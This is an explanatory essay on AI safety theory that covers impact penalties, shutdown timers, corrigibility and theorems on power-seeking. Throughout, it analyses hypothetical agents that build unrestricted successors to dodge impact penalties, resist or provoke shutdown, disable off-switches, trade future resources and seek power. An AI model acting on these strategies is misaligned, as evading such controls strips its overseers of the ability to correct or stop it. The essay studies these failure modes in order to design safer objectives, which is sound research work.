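where $d$ is some measure of the difference between two states. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the vase is intact in both states, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives as another advantage that an agent that doesn't act pays no penalty.

*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* shows how a successor can exploit this. Once the successor is running, the agent does nothing at every step. The baseline starts from the previous actual state, so whatever the successor has done is present in both the actual state and the baseline state. The two states are then identical, and $d(s_t, s'_t) = 0$. If the world is partly random, some penalty may remain, but it measures that randomness and gives the agent no reason to restrain its successor.

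Armstrong illustrates this with a robot on a grid. Its task is to get a robot onto a blue button. The penalty depends on how easily the agent could reach a red button. Suppose a reward for pressing the red button loses 10% of its value with each turn the agent takes to get there. From eight squares away, the agent's power to get that reward is $0.9^8$, or about 0.43. The penalty is the change in this power relative to doing nothing.

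| What the agent does this turn | Power after acting | Power had it done nothing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps one square towards the red button | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Switches on a successor that waits two turns | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Stays idle while the successor works | the same in both | the same in both | 0 |

The agent assembles the successor without legs, programs it, and attaches the legs last. Since the successor stands still for its first two turns, it can't affect how quickly the agent could reach the red button, so the agent loses no reward by switching it on. After that, the successor can do whatever the agent programmed it to do.

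The inaction baseline holds up better. If the penalty measures changes in the world, the agent gains nothing by having a successor make them. But the penalty in the grid example measures the agent's own power. Under this baseline, the agent has to stay at least eight squares from the red button, so it reaches the blue one by a winding corridor in 28 turns. A successor can take the direct route in nine, because the penalty doesn't depend on the successor's distance from the red button. So the agent does better by building a successor, provided that building it takes fewer than 19 turns and incurs no penalty.

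The agent must not control the successor once the successor starts to act, a condition that *Low impact agency* also stresses, because otherwise the successor's position would count towards the agent's own power. A penalty on gaining power therefore encourages the agent to build something that won't obey it. A penalty on losing power has the opposite effect. If the agent has to give its legs to the successor, it can no longer reach the red button itself, and it is penalised for this unless the successor will go there on command.

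### What the penalty registers while the agent builds

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind who had worked on these penalties, replied that Armstrong had analysed an incomplete version. The plain stepwise baseline misses every delayed effect, with or without a successor. An agent that lights a long fuse and then sits still gets no penalty when the bomb goes off. Researchers therefore add inaction rollouts, which predict what will happen if the agent does nothing from now on. For every number of turns $k$, the penalty compares the result of taking the action and then idling for $k$ turns with the result of idling for $k + 1$ turns. This penalises the agent for the explosion when it lights the fuse, and for what a successor will do when it switches the successor on.

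She said the successor in Armstrong's original example escaped the penalty because the red button counted only if the agent itself pressed it, and because the successor never went to the button. Designers could choose other rewards for the penalty to track, so that any successor would trigger at least one. For example, they could include a reward for reaching any state other than the one before the agent built the successor.

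Armstrong objected that this would require a definition of a subagent. Krakovna disagreed, because designers only need to recognise the starting state. She seems to be right, as the test does not depend on what caused the change. Armstrong's other objection is harder to answer. Designers want the agent to do something useful, so they must set the penalty low enough for it to act. Building a successor might then incur a smaller penalty than any safe way of doing the job, particularly if the successor can finely control whatever the penalty measures. Krakovna agreed that the comparison matters, but said she had only wanted to show that building a successor does not avoid the penalty.

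Krakovna also described a case in which the agent might benefit from building a successor. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing means crashing, so with rollouts every turn of the wheel counts as a large impact and the agent incurs a penalty at each bend. If it builds a successor to drive, it incurs a penalty only once, when it switches the successor on, and none while it then sits idle. She called this a general problem with rollouts that researchers needed to fix.

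In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong tried to show that a successor could escape even the improved penalty. Rollouts depend on what would happen if the agent behaved in ways it never will, such as idling for ten turns and then heading for the red button. The agent could build a successor that keeps the penalty low in those cases and acts without restriction otherwise. It could tell the successor which case it is in with a signal, such as an action with almost no impact. Krakovna doubted that a successor could satisfy the penalty for every possible delay unless it did nothing. The signal is also a problem, because a rollout that starts just after it would include the unrestricted successor's actions, unless the successor became careful again whenever the signals stopped. Armstrong agreed that he should redo the argument with examples, and the exchange leaves it unclear how much a successor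 could do without raising the penalty.

### What changes when only past achievements count

In the grid example, the agent gains from the successor because the task reward keeps counting the successor's work after the penalty has stopped. With an achievement reward, there is no period when the successor's work still counts but the penalty doesn't. After the deadline, the original agent's restrictions don't apply to the successor, but nothing the successor does earns the original agent any reward.

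As with the cauldron, a successor that finishes the job before the deadline can still earn the agent its reward. Suppose the agent can build either of two successors that behave identically until a deadline at hour 20, when one switches itself off and the other keeps running forever. Both give the agent the same $R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T$, so it is indifferent between them. In Armstrong's 2015 argument, an agent has a reason to remove the limits from its successor. An agent with an achievement reward gains nothing from what its successor does after the deadline, so that gives it no reason to remove a time limit, but it also has no reason to include one.

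Small differences in what the agent can get done before the deadline can therefore determine whether its successor switches off. If writing and testing an off-timer takes ten minutes that the agent could spend on the job, the agent leaves the timer out. It might also recruit an existing system that has no deadline because that is quicker than building a new one. Either choice results in a machine that may still be running years later and may resist being turned off, even though the agent was not trying to influence the future.

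In other cases, the agent would rather have a successor with a deadline. The coffee robot that cared about step 1,000 took control of the room first, even though this made it less likely to deliver the coffee on time. An agent with an achievement reward would not choose that robot as a helper if it could build one that went straight for the coffee. A successor with long-term plans may delay the job to secure its own future. The agent would also give up nothing to hide a successor or protect it after the deadline, and much the same is true of agents trained to be neutral about when they are shut down. That might make an unwanted successor easier for people to find, although the successor could hide itself.

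### Trading the future for help today

The agent has a reason to care what happens after the deadline if it can trade future resources for help now. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raised this objection to a design by David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, for an agent that works for a limited time and then shuts down. Wentworth imagined a robot that has ten minutes to fold laundry. Other agents around it may have goals with no time limit, and they would be willing to make that trade. The robot might therefore create a long-lasting child AI that seizes lots of resources, so that it can promise them to an agent in exchange for help with the folding.

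Suppose the robot has a 0.90 chance of finishing the laundry alone. Building the child AI takes two minutes, which would lower that chance to 0.85, but the other agent's help would raise it to 0.97. The robot builds the child AI in exchange for the help, even though it places no value on anything that happens after the tenth minute.

This is consistent with the causal-path criterion. Nothing the child AI does in the second hour can affect whether the robot folded the laundry in the first ten minutes, so the robot has no incentive to control the second hour. Its reward depends on whether the other agent decides to help, which happens before the deadline. The robot would deceive the other agent just as readily if it could.

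A sensible trading partner would know that the robot has nothing to gain by keeping its word once the ten minutes are up, and so would put little trust in its promise. The partner would want something it can check in advance, such as a child AI that is already running and working for the partner. The deadline therefore gives the robot a reason to hand over a working successor immediately.

Another commenter suggested that the partner does not need long-term goals. Suppose one agent works from hour 0 to hour 10, a second from hour 5 to hour 15, a third from hour 10 to hour 20, and so on. The first agent builds a data centre and trades it to the second for help before hour 10. The second can use it and then trade it to the third before hour 15. Each agent values the data centre partly for what the next one will give for it, much as a person might pay more for a house they can resell. The network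 can then accumulate power over a long period, although no agent in it cares about more than ten hours.

If every agent in the chain knows which one is last, none of them values anything that happens after the last agent's deadline. The chain then acts somewhat like a single agent with that deadline. If designers keep starting new agents, there may be no last one, in which case a ten-hour limit on each agent puts no time limit on the chain.

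Dalrymple agreed with Wentworth and added the objection to his proposal. He acknowledged that his design does not counter a reward for long-term power-seeking that comes from the agent's surroundings. He said it does avoid the additional incentive that agents with an endless time horizon have under almost any objective. He also thought there might be other cases of this kind.

How much trade matters depends on the setting. To trade, the laundry robot needs a partner who can help within ten minutes, wants something the robot can provide, and can check that the robot has provided it. The robot seems unlikely to find one. An agent with a year to run a business would meet many people and companies with long-term plans, and some might pay well for a capable machine that outlasts the agent. Designers could restrict whom the agent deals with, but that would be a separate safeguard.

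### How much the reward precludes

Armstrong wrote in 2019 that a reward for past achievements "precludes" the strategy of building a subagent and switching off. That is true if the strategy is to stop early and receive credit for what the successor does after the deadline. But the agent may still have reason to build a successor that helps before the deadline or that it can trade to somebody else. The reward also never penalises a successor that outlives the agent by accident, so it doesn't rule that out.

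Later proposals try to add the missing conditions on successors to an agent's objective. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) requires that any successor also respect shutdown commands. It proves that the probability of violating its safety conditions stays bounded even if an agent creates others, provided the agent has learned its values accurately enough and plans nearly optimally. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) penalises an agent for creating others that won't accept correction or that might create such agents themselves. Its analysis uses a simplified model in which the actions that create these unsafe successors are known. In practice, designers would have to identify those actions, and they would face the same questions about employees, corporations and scattered pieces of code that Armstrong could not answer in 2015.

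## A reward that makes an agent shut down on time

An agent that gets no reward after its deadline has no reason to resist shutdown, but it has no reason to turn itself off either. David Dalrymple's design for a time-limited agent gives it a reason to. The design rewards the agent for its task until a set time, then penalizes it heavily if it is still running. Dalrymple called this a shutdown timer. He was responding to Russell's example of a robot that resists shutdown because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Dalrymple answered that a robot can bring today's coffee even if it will be off tomorrow, and that designers can write one reward that requires both. He didn't claim that the idea was new, only that more people should know about it.

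### Why discounting never brings an end

Much of AI theory assumes an agent that runs forever and discounts exponentially, so each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by the same number $\delta$, between 0 and 1. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) gives the example of nine dollars due in period $t$, which are worth $9\delta^t$ dollars today. If $\delta$ is 0.99, a reward at step 600 has about 0.24% of the weight of the same reward now, but a large enough later reward can still outweigh earlier ones. Suppose an agent earns one point a step for 600 steps, and could earn 1,000 points a step from then on if it gained control of its surroundings. After discounting, the first 600 steps are worth about 100 points and everything later is worth about 240.

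Designers could cap the reward at one point per step. At the start, everything after step 600 would then be worth at most 0.24 points to the agent. But the agent always discounts from its current step, so when it reaches step 600, that same future is worth up to 100 points. The agent then has as much reason to keep running as it had at the start, and this is still true at step 6,000.

Exponential discounting is popular partly because it makes the mathematics easy. According to *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, the economist Paul Samuelson, who first proposed it, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary. Exponential discounting assumes stationarity, which roughly means that delaying two rewards by the same amount never changes which one an agent prefers. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, concedes that stationarity has little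 appeal as a norm on its own, but he tries to derive it from two premises that have more. The best-known advantage of exponential discounting is that it keeps an agent's plans consistent over time.

### A deadline that doesn't change the agent's mind

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give the example of people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but who, when the 30 days have passed, take the $100 instead of waiting one more day for the $110. These people have time-inconsistent preferences, because they abandon their plan without having learned anything new.

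Preference reversals matter for shutdown because an agent that foresees one may give something up to prevent it. If a deadline made the agent's later preferences conflict with its present ones, the agent might rewrite its own code before the deadline, or build a successor that kept its present preferences.

Whether a time limit causes this problem depends on how designers state it. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about rewards at the current step and the next one. It can collect a single reward whenever it likes, and the reward grows from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The agent first plans to take the 2/3 at the second step. When that step comes, the 3/4 is only one step away, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and earns nothing. An agent that discounts exponentially with $\delta = 0.9$ takes the 3/4 at the third step.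 An agent that counts rewards equally up to step 10 and ignores later ones waits until step 10 and takes 10/11, without ever changing its plan.

Their main theorem says exactly which agents are consistent. Let $d_t^k$ be the weight that the agent at step $k$ gives to a reward at step $t$. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

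$$d_t^k = \alpha_k d_t^1 \quad \text{for all } t \geq k$$

In other words, as time passes, the weights on the remaining steps may all grow or shrink, but only by the same factor. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which plan is best. If the ratio between two weights did change, someone could offer the agent a choice between rewards at those two steps, with amounts that would make it change its mind later. With a fixed deadline, such as noon, the weights are 1 up to the deadline and 0 after it, whatever the current step is, so the condition holds with $\alpha_k = 1$. The condition fails if the deadline keeps moving, as it does when the agent always counts rewards over the next ten minutes.

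The theorem also explains why exponential discounting seemed to be the only option. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, exponential discounting is the only consistent rule, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955. An agent with a clock can instead use weights that depend on the date. The drawback, as Lattimore and Hutter note, is that designers have to know the agent's lifetime in advance.

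Dalrymple lets the whole reward function depend on the time step, not only its weight. The agent may earn reward for folding laundry at step 599 and for something quite different at step 601. Its plans stay consistent because the score for a whole history is the score for its first part plus the score for the rest, counted from the time when the rest begins. Nothing the agent does later changes the first part's score, so at every step it maximises what remains of the same total.

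Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms need only a small change to handle this. Many of them estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For a reward that depends on the clock, the estimate takes the time as another input:

$$Q(t,s,a) = R_t(s,a) + E\left[\max_{a'} Q(t+1,s',a')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. After the last step, $Q$ is zero. A program that knows how the environment works can therefore start at the end and calculate backwards, without any discounting to keep the sum finite.

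### Joining the task to the shutdown

Dalrymple's basic unit is a reward function that covers a fixed length of time. Designers can join two of them so that the second takes effect when the first ends, with its time counted from zero. The result is another reward function with a fixed length, so designers can join a third to it, and so on. The agent maximises the total reward from the beginning, so it already prepares for the second period during the first.

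In the shutdown timer, the first reward covers a task of $T$ steps, with a reward between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ at each step. The total rewards from two attempts at the task can differ by at most $W = T(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$, the task range. The second reward, which can last for a single step, is 0 if the agent is off and $-CW$ if it is still on, where the designers choose $C > 1$.

Suppose for now that at least one policy is certain to have the agent off in time. The proof compares this policy with an optimal one. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent is off at the check under the optimal policy. It can't earn more than $T r_{\max}$ from the task, and it incurs the penalty with probability $1-p$, so its expected score is at most

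$$T r_{\max} - (1-p)CW$$

The policy that is certain to turn off never incurs the penalty. Even if it does the task as badly as possible, it scores at least $T r_{\min}$, which equals $T r_{\max} - W$. An optimal policy can't score less than this, so

$$T r_{\max} - (1-p)CW \geq T r_{\max} - W$$

Rearranging gives $(1-p)C \leq 1$, and therefore

$$p \geq 1 - \frac{1}{C}$$

Suppose a robot folds laundry for ten minutes, with one step per second and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The task range is then 600, and if $C$ is 100, the penalty for still being on is 60,000 points. A 2% chance of still being on would lose the robot 1,200 points on average, twice the most it can earn from the task. A 1% chance would lose it 600, so a robot that ran this risk and folded perfectly would only match one that turned off at once and folded nothing. The optimal robot is therefore off with a probability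 of at least 99%.

The real probability of shutting down on time will usually be higher than the proof guarantees, because the proof allows for a robot that gains all 600 points by risking a late shutdown. If taking that risk gains only six points, the robot will accept at most a one in 10,000 chance of shutting down late. If it can finish the laundry and still be certain to turn off in time, it won't accept any risk.

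Linsefors also gave her agent a reason to be off, but that term was worth at most one point, no matter how many points the agent could earn from the task. On the laundry task, a robot would give up that point for two extra points from folding. Dalrymple avoids this by making the penalty proportional to the task range.

With the penalty, the last reward comes at step 601, one step after the task ends. By the causal-path criterion, the robot can have an incentive to control whether it is off at step 601, but none to control anything later, such as whether someone turns it on again at step 602. Designers could make the second period longer to give the robot an incentive to stay off, but it might then also have an incentive to control anyone who could restart it.

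Dalrymple argued that an optimal agent would not tamper with its clock, because slowing the clock would leave the agent still running at the time of the check, which its current reward function penalizes heavily. The argument holds only if the penalty depends on the real time and not on a clock that the agent can stop.

### When turning off can fail

TekhneMakre, a commenter on Dalrymple's proposal, questioned whether an agent could ever be certain of shutting down. The agent can foresee that it won't be completely sure that the time is up or that it has shut down. This gives it an incentive to keep some control over the world afterwards, so that something can shut it down properly if it is still running and there is still time. The definition of shutdown would have to rule out this influence, even though the agent is searching for ways to have it.

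Dalrymple replied that he needed only the simpler assumption that some policy is certain to work, and that this was not terribly inaccurate. A cosmic ray could flip a bit, so an agent that understood its own hardware might conclude that none of its actions were perfectly reliable. But an agent that learns by trial and error would probably never see evidence of this. TekhneMakre cited Cromwell's rule. Arbital uses the rule to make Bostrom's point that a sensible agent is never completely certain it has succeeded, and such an agent will not regard any policy as certain to turn it off.

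The guarantee holds up well without this assumption. Suppose ordinary shutdown fails with probability $\varepsilon$. The second policy in the proof now loses $\varepsilon CW$ on average, and the same steps give

$$p \geq 1 - \varepsilon - \frac{1}{C}$$

The amount the agent would give up to make its shutdown more reliable changes much more. It is at most the expected penalty, $\varepsilon C$ times the task range. The table shows both for the laundry robot, with a failure rate of one in 1,000.

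| $C$ | Minimum chance of being off if shutdown never fails | Minimum chance if it fails once in 1,000 times | Expected penalty from those failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 89.9% | 6 points |
| 100 | 99% | 98.9% | 60 points |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 600 points |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | just under 99.9% | 600,000 points |

If $C$ is 100, the expected penalty is 0.1 times the task range. The robot could build a guard, a second machine that makes sure the robot is off. If this took two minutes of folding time, the robot would lose 120 points to save at most 60, so it wouldn't build one. It would build a guard that took only 30 seconds and worked every time. If $C$ is 1,000,000, the expected penalty is 1,000 times the task range, so the robot would abandon the laundry and spend all ten minutes making its shutdown more reliable, even if this removed only a small part of the risk. Such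 a large penalty has little benefit for designers, since raising $C$ from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises the guarantee by only about 0.1 percentage points.

Dalrymple's reply relied on this kind of cost. He guessed that if designers keep $1 - 1/C$ at or below $1 - \varepsilon$, the agent will gain too little from making its shutdown certain to justify building a successor for that purpose. But this condition allows any $C$ up to $1/\varepsilon$, which is 1,000 in this example, and at that value the robot might give up the entire task to remove the risk. $C$ has to be well below $1/\varepsilon$ for his reply to work, so designers need at least a rough idea of how often shutdown fails.

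TekhneMakre also objected that an agent that finishes its task early may give up almost no reward by building a guard. If the laundry robot can earn no more reward after minute five, it loses none by spending the remaining five minutes building a guard, so it will build one for even the smallest gain in reliability.

The robot could more simply turn off at minute five and try again if it finds itself still running. If each attempt independently fails once in 1,000 times, both fail only once in a million times, and the expected penalty falls from 60 points to 0.06. A guard would then be useful mainly against failures that the robot can't notice or that would defeat every attempt. Keeping the guard running after the deadline would add even less, at most 0.00006 points if shutdown fails once in 1,000 times and the robot sees a one-in-a-million chance that its clock is wrong and the check is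 still to come. But the robot loses no points by doing so, so the guard may well stay on unless the definition of shutdown covers it too.

These gains are so small that a slight penalty, such as Linsefors's penalty for time, could cancel them. At 0.001 points per step, a minute's work on a guard would cancel a gain of 0.06. TekhneMakre suggested combining the timer with satisficing, so that the agent accepts any plan that is good enough. Arbital's example is an agent that carries out any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling a cauldron and then does no more, though this rule doesn't forbid excessive effort. Dalrymple agreed that the two ideas fit together and suggested that the agent could also use as little energy as possible once its expected score had reached its maximum. If saving energy only breaks ties between equally good plans, it won't stop a robot that can still gain 0.06 points.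 It would help if the robot started saving energy as soon as its score was good enough.

### What the agent still has reason to do before the deadline

The timer limits how long the agent can benefit from power, but doesn't stop it from seeking power within that time. In Dalrymple's example, the laundry robot has ten minutes, so it has no reason to start taking over the world if that takes at least a day. But it might be able to protect itself from shutdown in two minutes, leaving eight for folding. This is worth doing if it thinks the chance of premature shutdown is more than 20%.

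That figure assumes that a premature shutdown loses the robot all its reward, as it would if it came at the very beginning. If the shutdown were equally likely to come at any moment, the robot would lose half the reward on average, and would protect itself only if the chance of premature shutdown were above 40%. But if the robot is rewarded only for finishing the laundry, and this takes less than eight minutes, it can spend the two minutes protecting itself without losing any reward. Even a tiny chance of premature shutdown then gives it a reason to do so. A tight schedule therefore makes the timer safer, at least against precautions that take time.

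Dalrymple still considered this much better than an agent with no time limit. Such an agent might gain so much from the resources of the universe that even a tiny chance of shutdown would be a large expected loss, and it could decide to neglect its task for a while to take over the world. The laundry robot can lose at most 600 points, so it will never give up more than that to prevent a shutdown.

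In other cases, the task itself introduces long-term planning. Suppose an agent is rewarded for imitating a person who saves money, makes allies and avoids danger because she expects to live for decades. If the agent copies her well for ten minutes, it will do the same things, even though it gains nothing from their later effects. Trading with agents that have no deadline creates a similar problem, and training can too, if the agent learns a goal with no time limit.

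Some tasks are also too large for a short window. Dalrymple says the design can't be used directly for something like saving the world. An agent with enough time and options to do that could also take control of the world, and it would probably prefer to take control first, to secure its reward for the rest of the period. People might not easily recover from the damage after it had shut down. Another commenter pointed out that if a large project is divided into short tasks, an agent has no reason to make its part last, as with the cracked cauldron.

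### Why a timer is easier than an off-switch

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studied the harder problem of making an agent shut down when people press a button. Until then, the agent should do its normal job without trying to cause or prevent a press. Any successors it builds should obey the button too. The paper explored several designs, but none met all of these conditions.

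In the model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent gets its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed payoff for shutting down if somebody does. Two theorems show that the agent will accept a loss to make a press less likely if this payoff is too low, or more likely if it is too high.

Suppose normal work is worth 1, and the programmers have a 30% chance of pressing the button if the agent leaves them alone. The agent could also hinder or provoke them, but either would lower the value of its work to 0.95.

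| What the agent does | Chance of a press | Score if shutdown pays 0.5 | Score if it pays 1 | Score if it pays 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the programmers alone | 0.30 | 0.850 | 1.000 | 1.150 |
| Hinders them | 0.10 | 0.905 | 0.955 | 1.005 |
| Provokes them | 0.60 | 0.680 | 0.980 | 1.280 |

The agent interferes with the programmers unless the payoff is between 0.775 and about 1.07. Soares and colleagues warn that a high payoff could be very dangerous, because an agent that can't press the button itself might do harm on purpose to get the programmers to press it.

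Setting the payoff to 1 solves the problem in this small example, but in practice designers don't know how well the agent could do in either case. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes Armstrong's early attempt to have the agent calculate the right payoff itself, by adding a bonus to the shutdown utility that makes the two cases equal. But the bonus also grows if the agent becomes worse at shutting down, so, as with Soares's suspend button, the agent has no reason to keep its shutdown code. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* traces the difficulty to expected utility maximisation. An agent that maximises expected utility lacks the kind of gap in its preferences that would make it refuse to give up anything to get the button pressed or to keep it unpressed.

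A timer avoids all this because the agent can't affect whether step 601 arrives. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call an event "unriggable" if its probability is the same under every policy. If a change of reward depends on an unriggable event, the agent gains nothing by trying to influence that event, however much better one side of the change is for it. The laundry robot can earn up to 600 points before the change and lose 60,000 after it, but it can't delay the change. A press is riggable, so any difference between the two sides gives the agent a reason to influence the programmers.

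One commenter thought that Dalrymple had reinvented seamless transition, a method from the same paper. It switches an agent from one reward to another at a set time and, like Armstrong's compensatory reward, adds a corrective reward at the switch to cover the difference in expected value. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent then acts optimally for the old reward until the switch and for the new one afterwards.

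The running example is a robot at a concert that is rewarded for giving wristbands to people over 18, and later for serving drinks to people with wristbands. If it maximises the sum of the two rewards, it gives everyone a wristband. This earns it about 0.99 points per visitor, compared with about 0.50 for giving them only to people who look old enough. With the correction, the robot gains nothing at the door from drinks it will serve later, so it goes back to judging people by how old they look.

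Dalrymple replied that he was solving a different and technically easier problem. Until the handover, an agent with the correction behaves as though the old reward will continue, which is what he wanted to avoid. Suppose designers used the correction to switch the laundry robot from folding to shutdown at minute ten. The robot would spend those ten minutes acting as though it had years of folding ahead. It might lock the door, buy up detergent and disable its off-switch, because these steps would help with later folding and the correction compensates it for the reward it loses at the switch. With the timer, the robot plans from the start for the folding to end.

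The timer is also more stable under self-modification than the corrective reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the corrective reward, and they suggest a small adjustment to give it a reason to keep the correction. An agent that deleted its shutdown penalty would probably still be running at step 601. Its current reward function counts that as a loss of 60,000 points, so the agent has a strong reason to keep the penalty.

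The timer gives the people in charge no role. TekhneMakre pointed out that the agent doesn't accept correction from anyone, and Dalrymple agreed that "bounded optimisation" might be a better name for it than corrigibility. If someone notices a fault at minute three, the robot may still resist shutdown, because it would lose seven minutes of reward. A very large penalty could have the opposite effect and give the robot a reason to make people switch it off, perhaps by frightening them. The agent with too high a payoff in *Corrigibility* has the same incentive. Suppose the robot's own shutdown fails once in 1,000 times, while a switch on the wall always works. If $C$ is 1,000,000, having someone use the switch saves the robot 600,000 points on average, and the laundry is worth at most 600.

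People can still make decisions between one period and the next. Another commenter suggested that an agent could pause by default after a set time and its operators could then decide whether to give it another period, with shorter periods as agents become more dangerous. Dalrymple agreed and said he used this pattern twice in a larger plan. In that plan, human operators would decide every few days whether to redeploy the main agent, which would give most of its work to narrower agents with much tighter limits. He added that for the pause to work, training must not credit the agent with reward it earns after the operators restart it, because otherwise it could learn to influence their decision.

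## Objectives over final states, histories and actions

Unlike a future-state utility, an achievement reward stops counting at a deadline and depends on what happens along the way instead of on how things end. The deadline removes any incentive to control later events, because they can't affect the score. It is less clear whether it helps to reward what happens along the way. Theorems by Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, suggest that a randomly chosen objective over whole histories gives an agent even more reason to keep running, although some researchers hope that such objectives could make an agent easier to switch off.

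### Counting the objectives that favour power

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) aim to state the instrumental convergence thesis mathematically. They take a Markov decision process with finitely many states, leave out the reward function, and ask what the best policies would look like across all possible reward functions.

They define an agent's power in a state $s$ as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

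$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta} \, E_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the discount factor, $R$ is a randomly drawn reward function, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest expected discounted reward the agent can get under $R$ when it starts from $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change the reward for the state it is already in, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the expected value of one draw. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws.

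The theorems concern "most" reward functions, which Turner and colleagues define by counting rearrangements. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. If a reward function gives these three outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0, there are six possible orders. Death has the value 10 in two of them, so going right is best in the other four. The same holds for any three different values. Whenever death is best, swapping its value with the cherry's or the apple's makes survival best, so at least twice as many orders favour survival.

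Turner and colleagues prove that this kind of swap also works in larger environments. Suppose the options after one action include a copy of all the options after another, with different states in the same arrangement. Under some further conditions on how the agent can reach those states, the action with more options is optimal for most reward functions at every discount factor. By the same way of counting, it also leads to at least as much power. However, few environments contain such exact copies.

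Another theorem covers many more environments, but only for agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited time. Rewards from the first thousand steps don't affect this average, so only the states where the agent ends up matter. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any given state, the agent does not end up staying there under most reward functions. An agent that has shut down can't leave the off state, so under most reward functions it avoids shutdown. They conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

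The result weakens as the agent looks less far ahead. With $\delta = 0$, the agent compares only the rewards of the states it can reach in one step. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, each of those states is equally likely to be the best one, no matter how many options lie beyond it.

Turner later quantified this tendency in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. He argues that if one set of options contains $n$ separate copies of another, the larger set is optimal for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the rearrangements of any reward function. Pac-Man has two outcomes on the right and one on the left, so going right is optimal for at least 2/3 of the rearrangements. If staying alive gave an agent a million possible outcomes and dying gave it one, at most about one rearrangement in a million would favour death.

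These results do not imply that every optimal agent gathers as much power as it can. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. They also say they don't yet know when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take power away from others.

### Agents that fall short of optimal

Trained agents are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. It applies to any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is retargetable from outcomes $A$ to outcomes $B$ if a single rearrangement turns every setting that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$. If $n$ rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, at least $n$ times as many settings favour $B$ as favour $A$.

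The procedure doesn't have to be intelligent. In one example, it takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to his death only if the number is 1. Changing the 1 to any other number saves him, so five of the six settings favour survival. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that sends him to the ghost at every setting, because that procedure is not retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli then apply this to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. At the start, the player can move up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose every action except moving down leads to death. If an agent gets a random reward for each action and picks the action with the highest reward, it moves down one time in five, so it usually dies. If the random rewards instead depend on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps, the agent usually survives and leaves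 the first room, because many more screens are possible outside that room than inside it.

With a learning algorithm, the result depends on how well it explores. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, so rearranging the rewards cannot make it leave. A better algorithm might be able to reach both a key in the first room and a sword three rooms away. It would stay in the first room if the key were worth more, and swapping the two values would make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that as training methods improve, designers will be able to use them to pursue more kinds of outcome, and that most of the resulting agents will then seek power. They think procedures that are retargetable only over actions are less worrying but also less useful.

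### A robot that can switch off or stack bricks

A small example shows how the three kinds of objective compare. A robot first chooses whether to switch off or continue. Then, in each of two steps, it sends a command to add a brick to a pile or to add nothing. The command has no effect if the robot is off. After each step, the robot sees how many bricks are in the pile, or a blank screen if it is off.

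If the robot continues, it can see the counts 0 then 0, 0 then 1, 1 then 1, or 1 then 2. These four observation histories end in only three states, with zero, one or two bricks. If the robot switches off, there is only one final state and one observation history, but still four possible sequences of commands.

Suppose designers draw each outcome's utility independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the robot should continue is the share of outcomes it can reach only by continuing.

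| What gets a random utility | Outcomes if the robot switches off | Outcomes if it continues | Chance that continuing is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Observation history | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Sequence of actions | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

The robot is more likely to continue if its objective scores observation histories rather than final states, because different histories can end in the same state. With ten brick-laying steps instead of two, a robot that continues has 11 possible final states and 1,024 possible observation histories. The chance that continuing is best is then 11/12 (about 0.92) if the objective scores final states and about 0.999 if it scores observation histories. It is still 1/2 if the objective scores sequences of actions.

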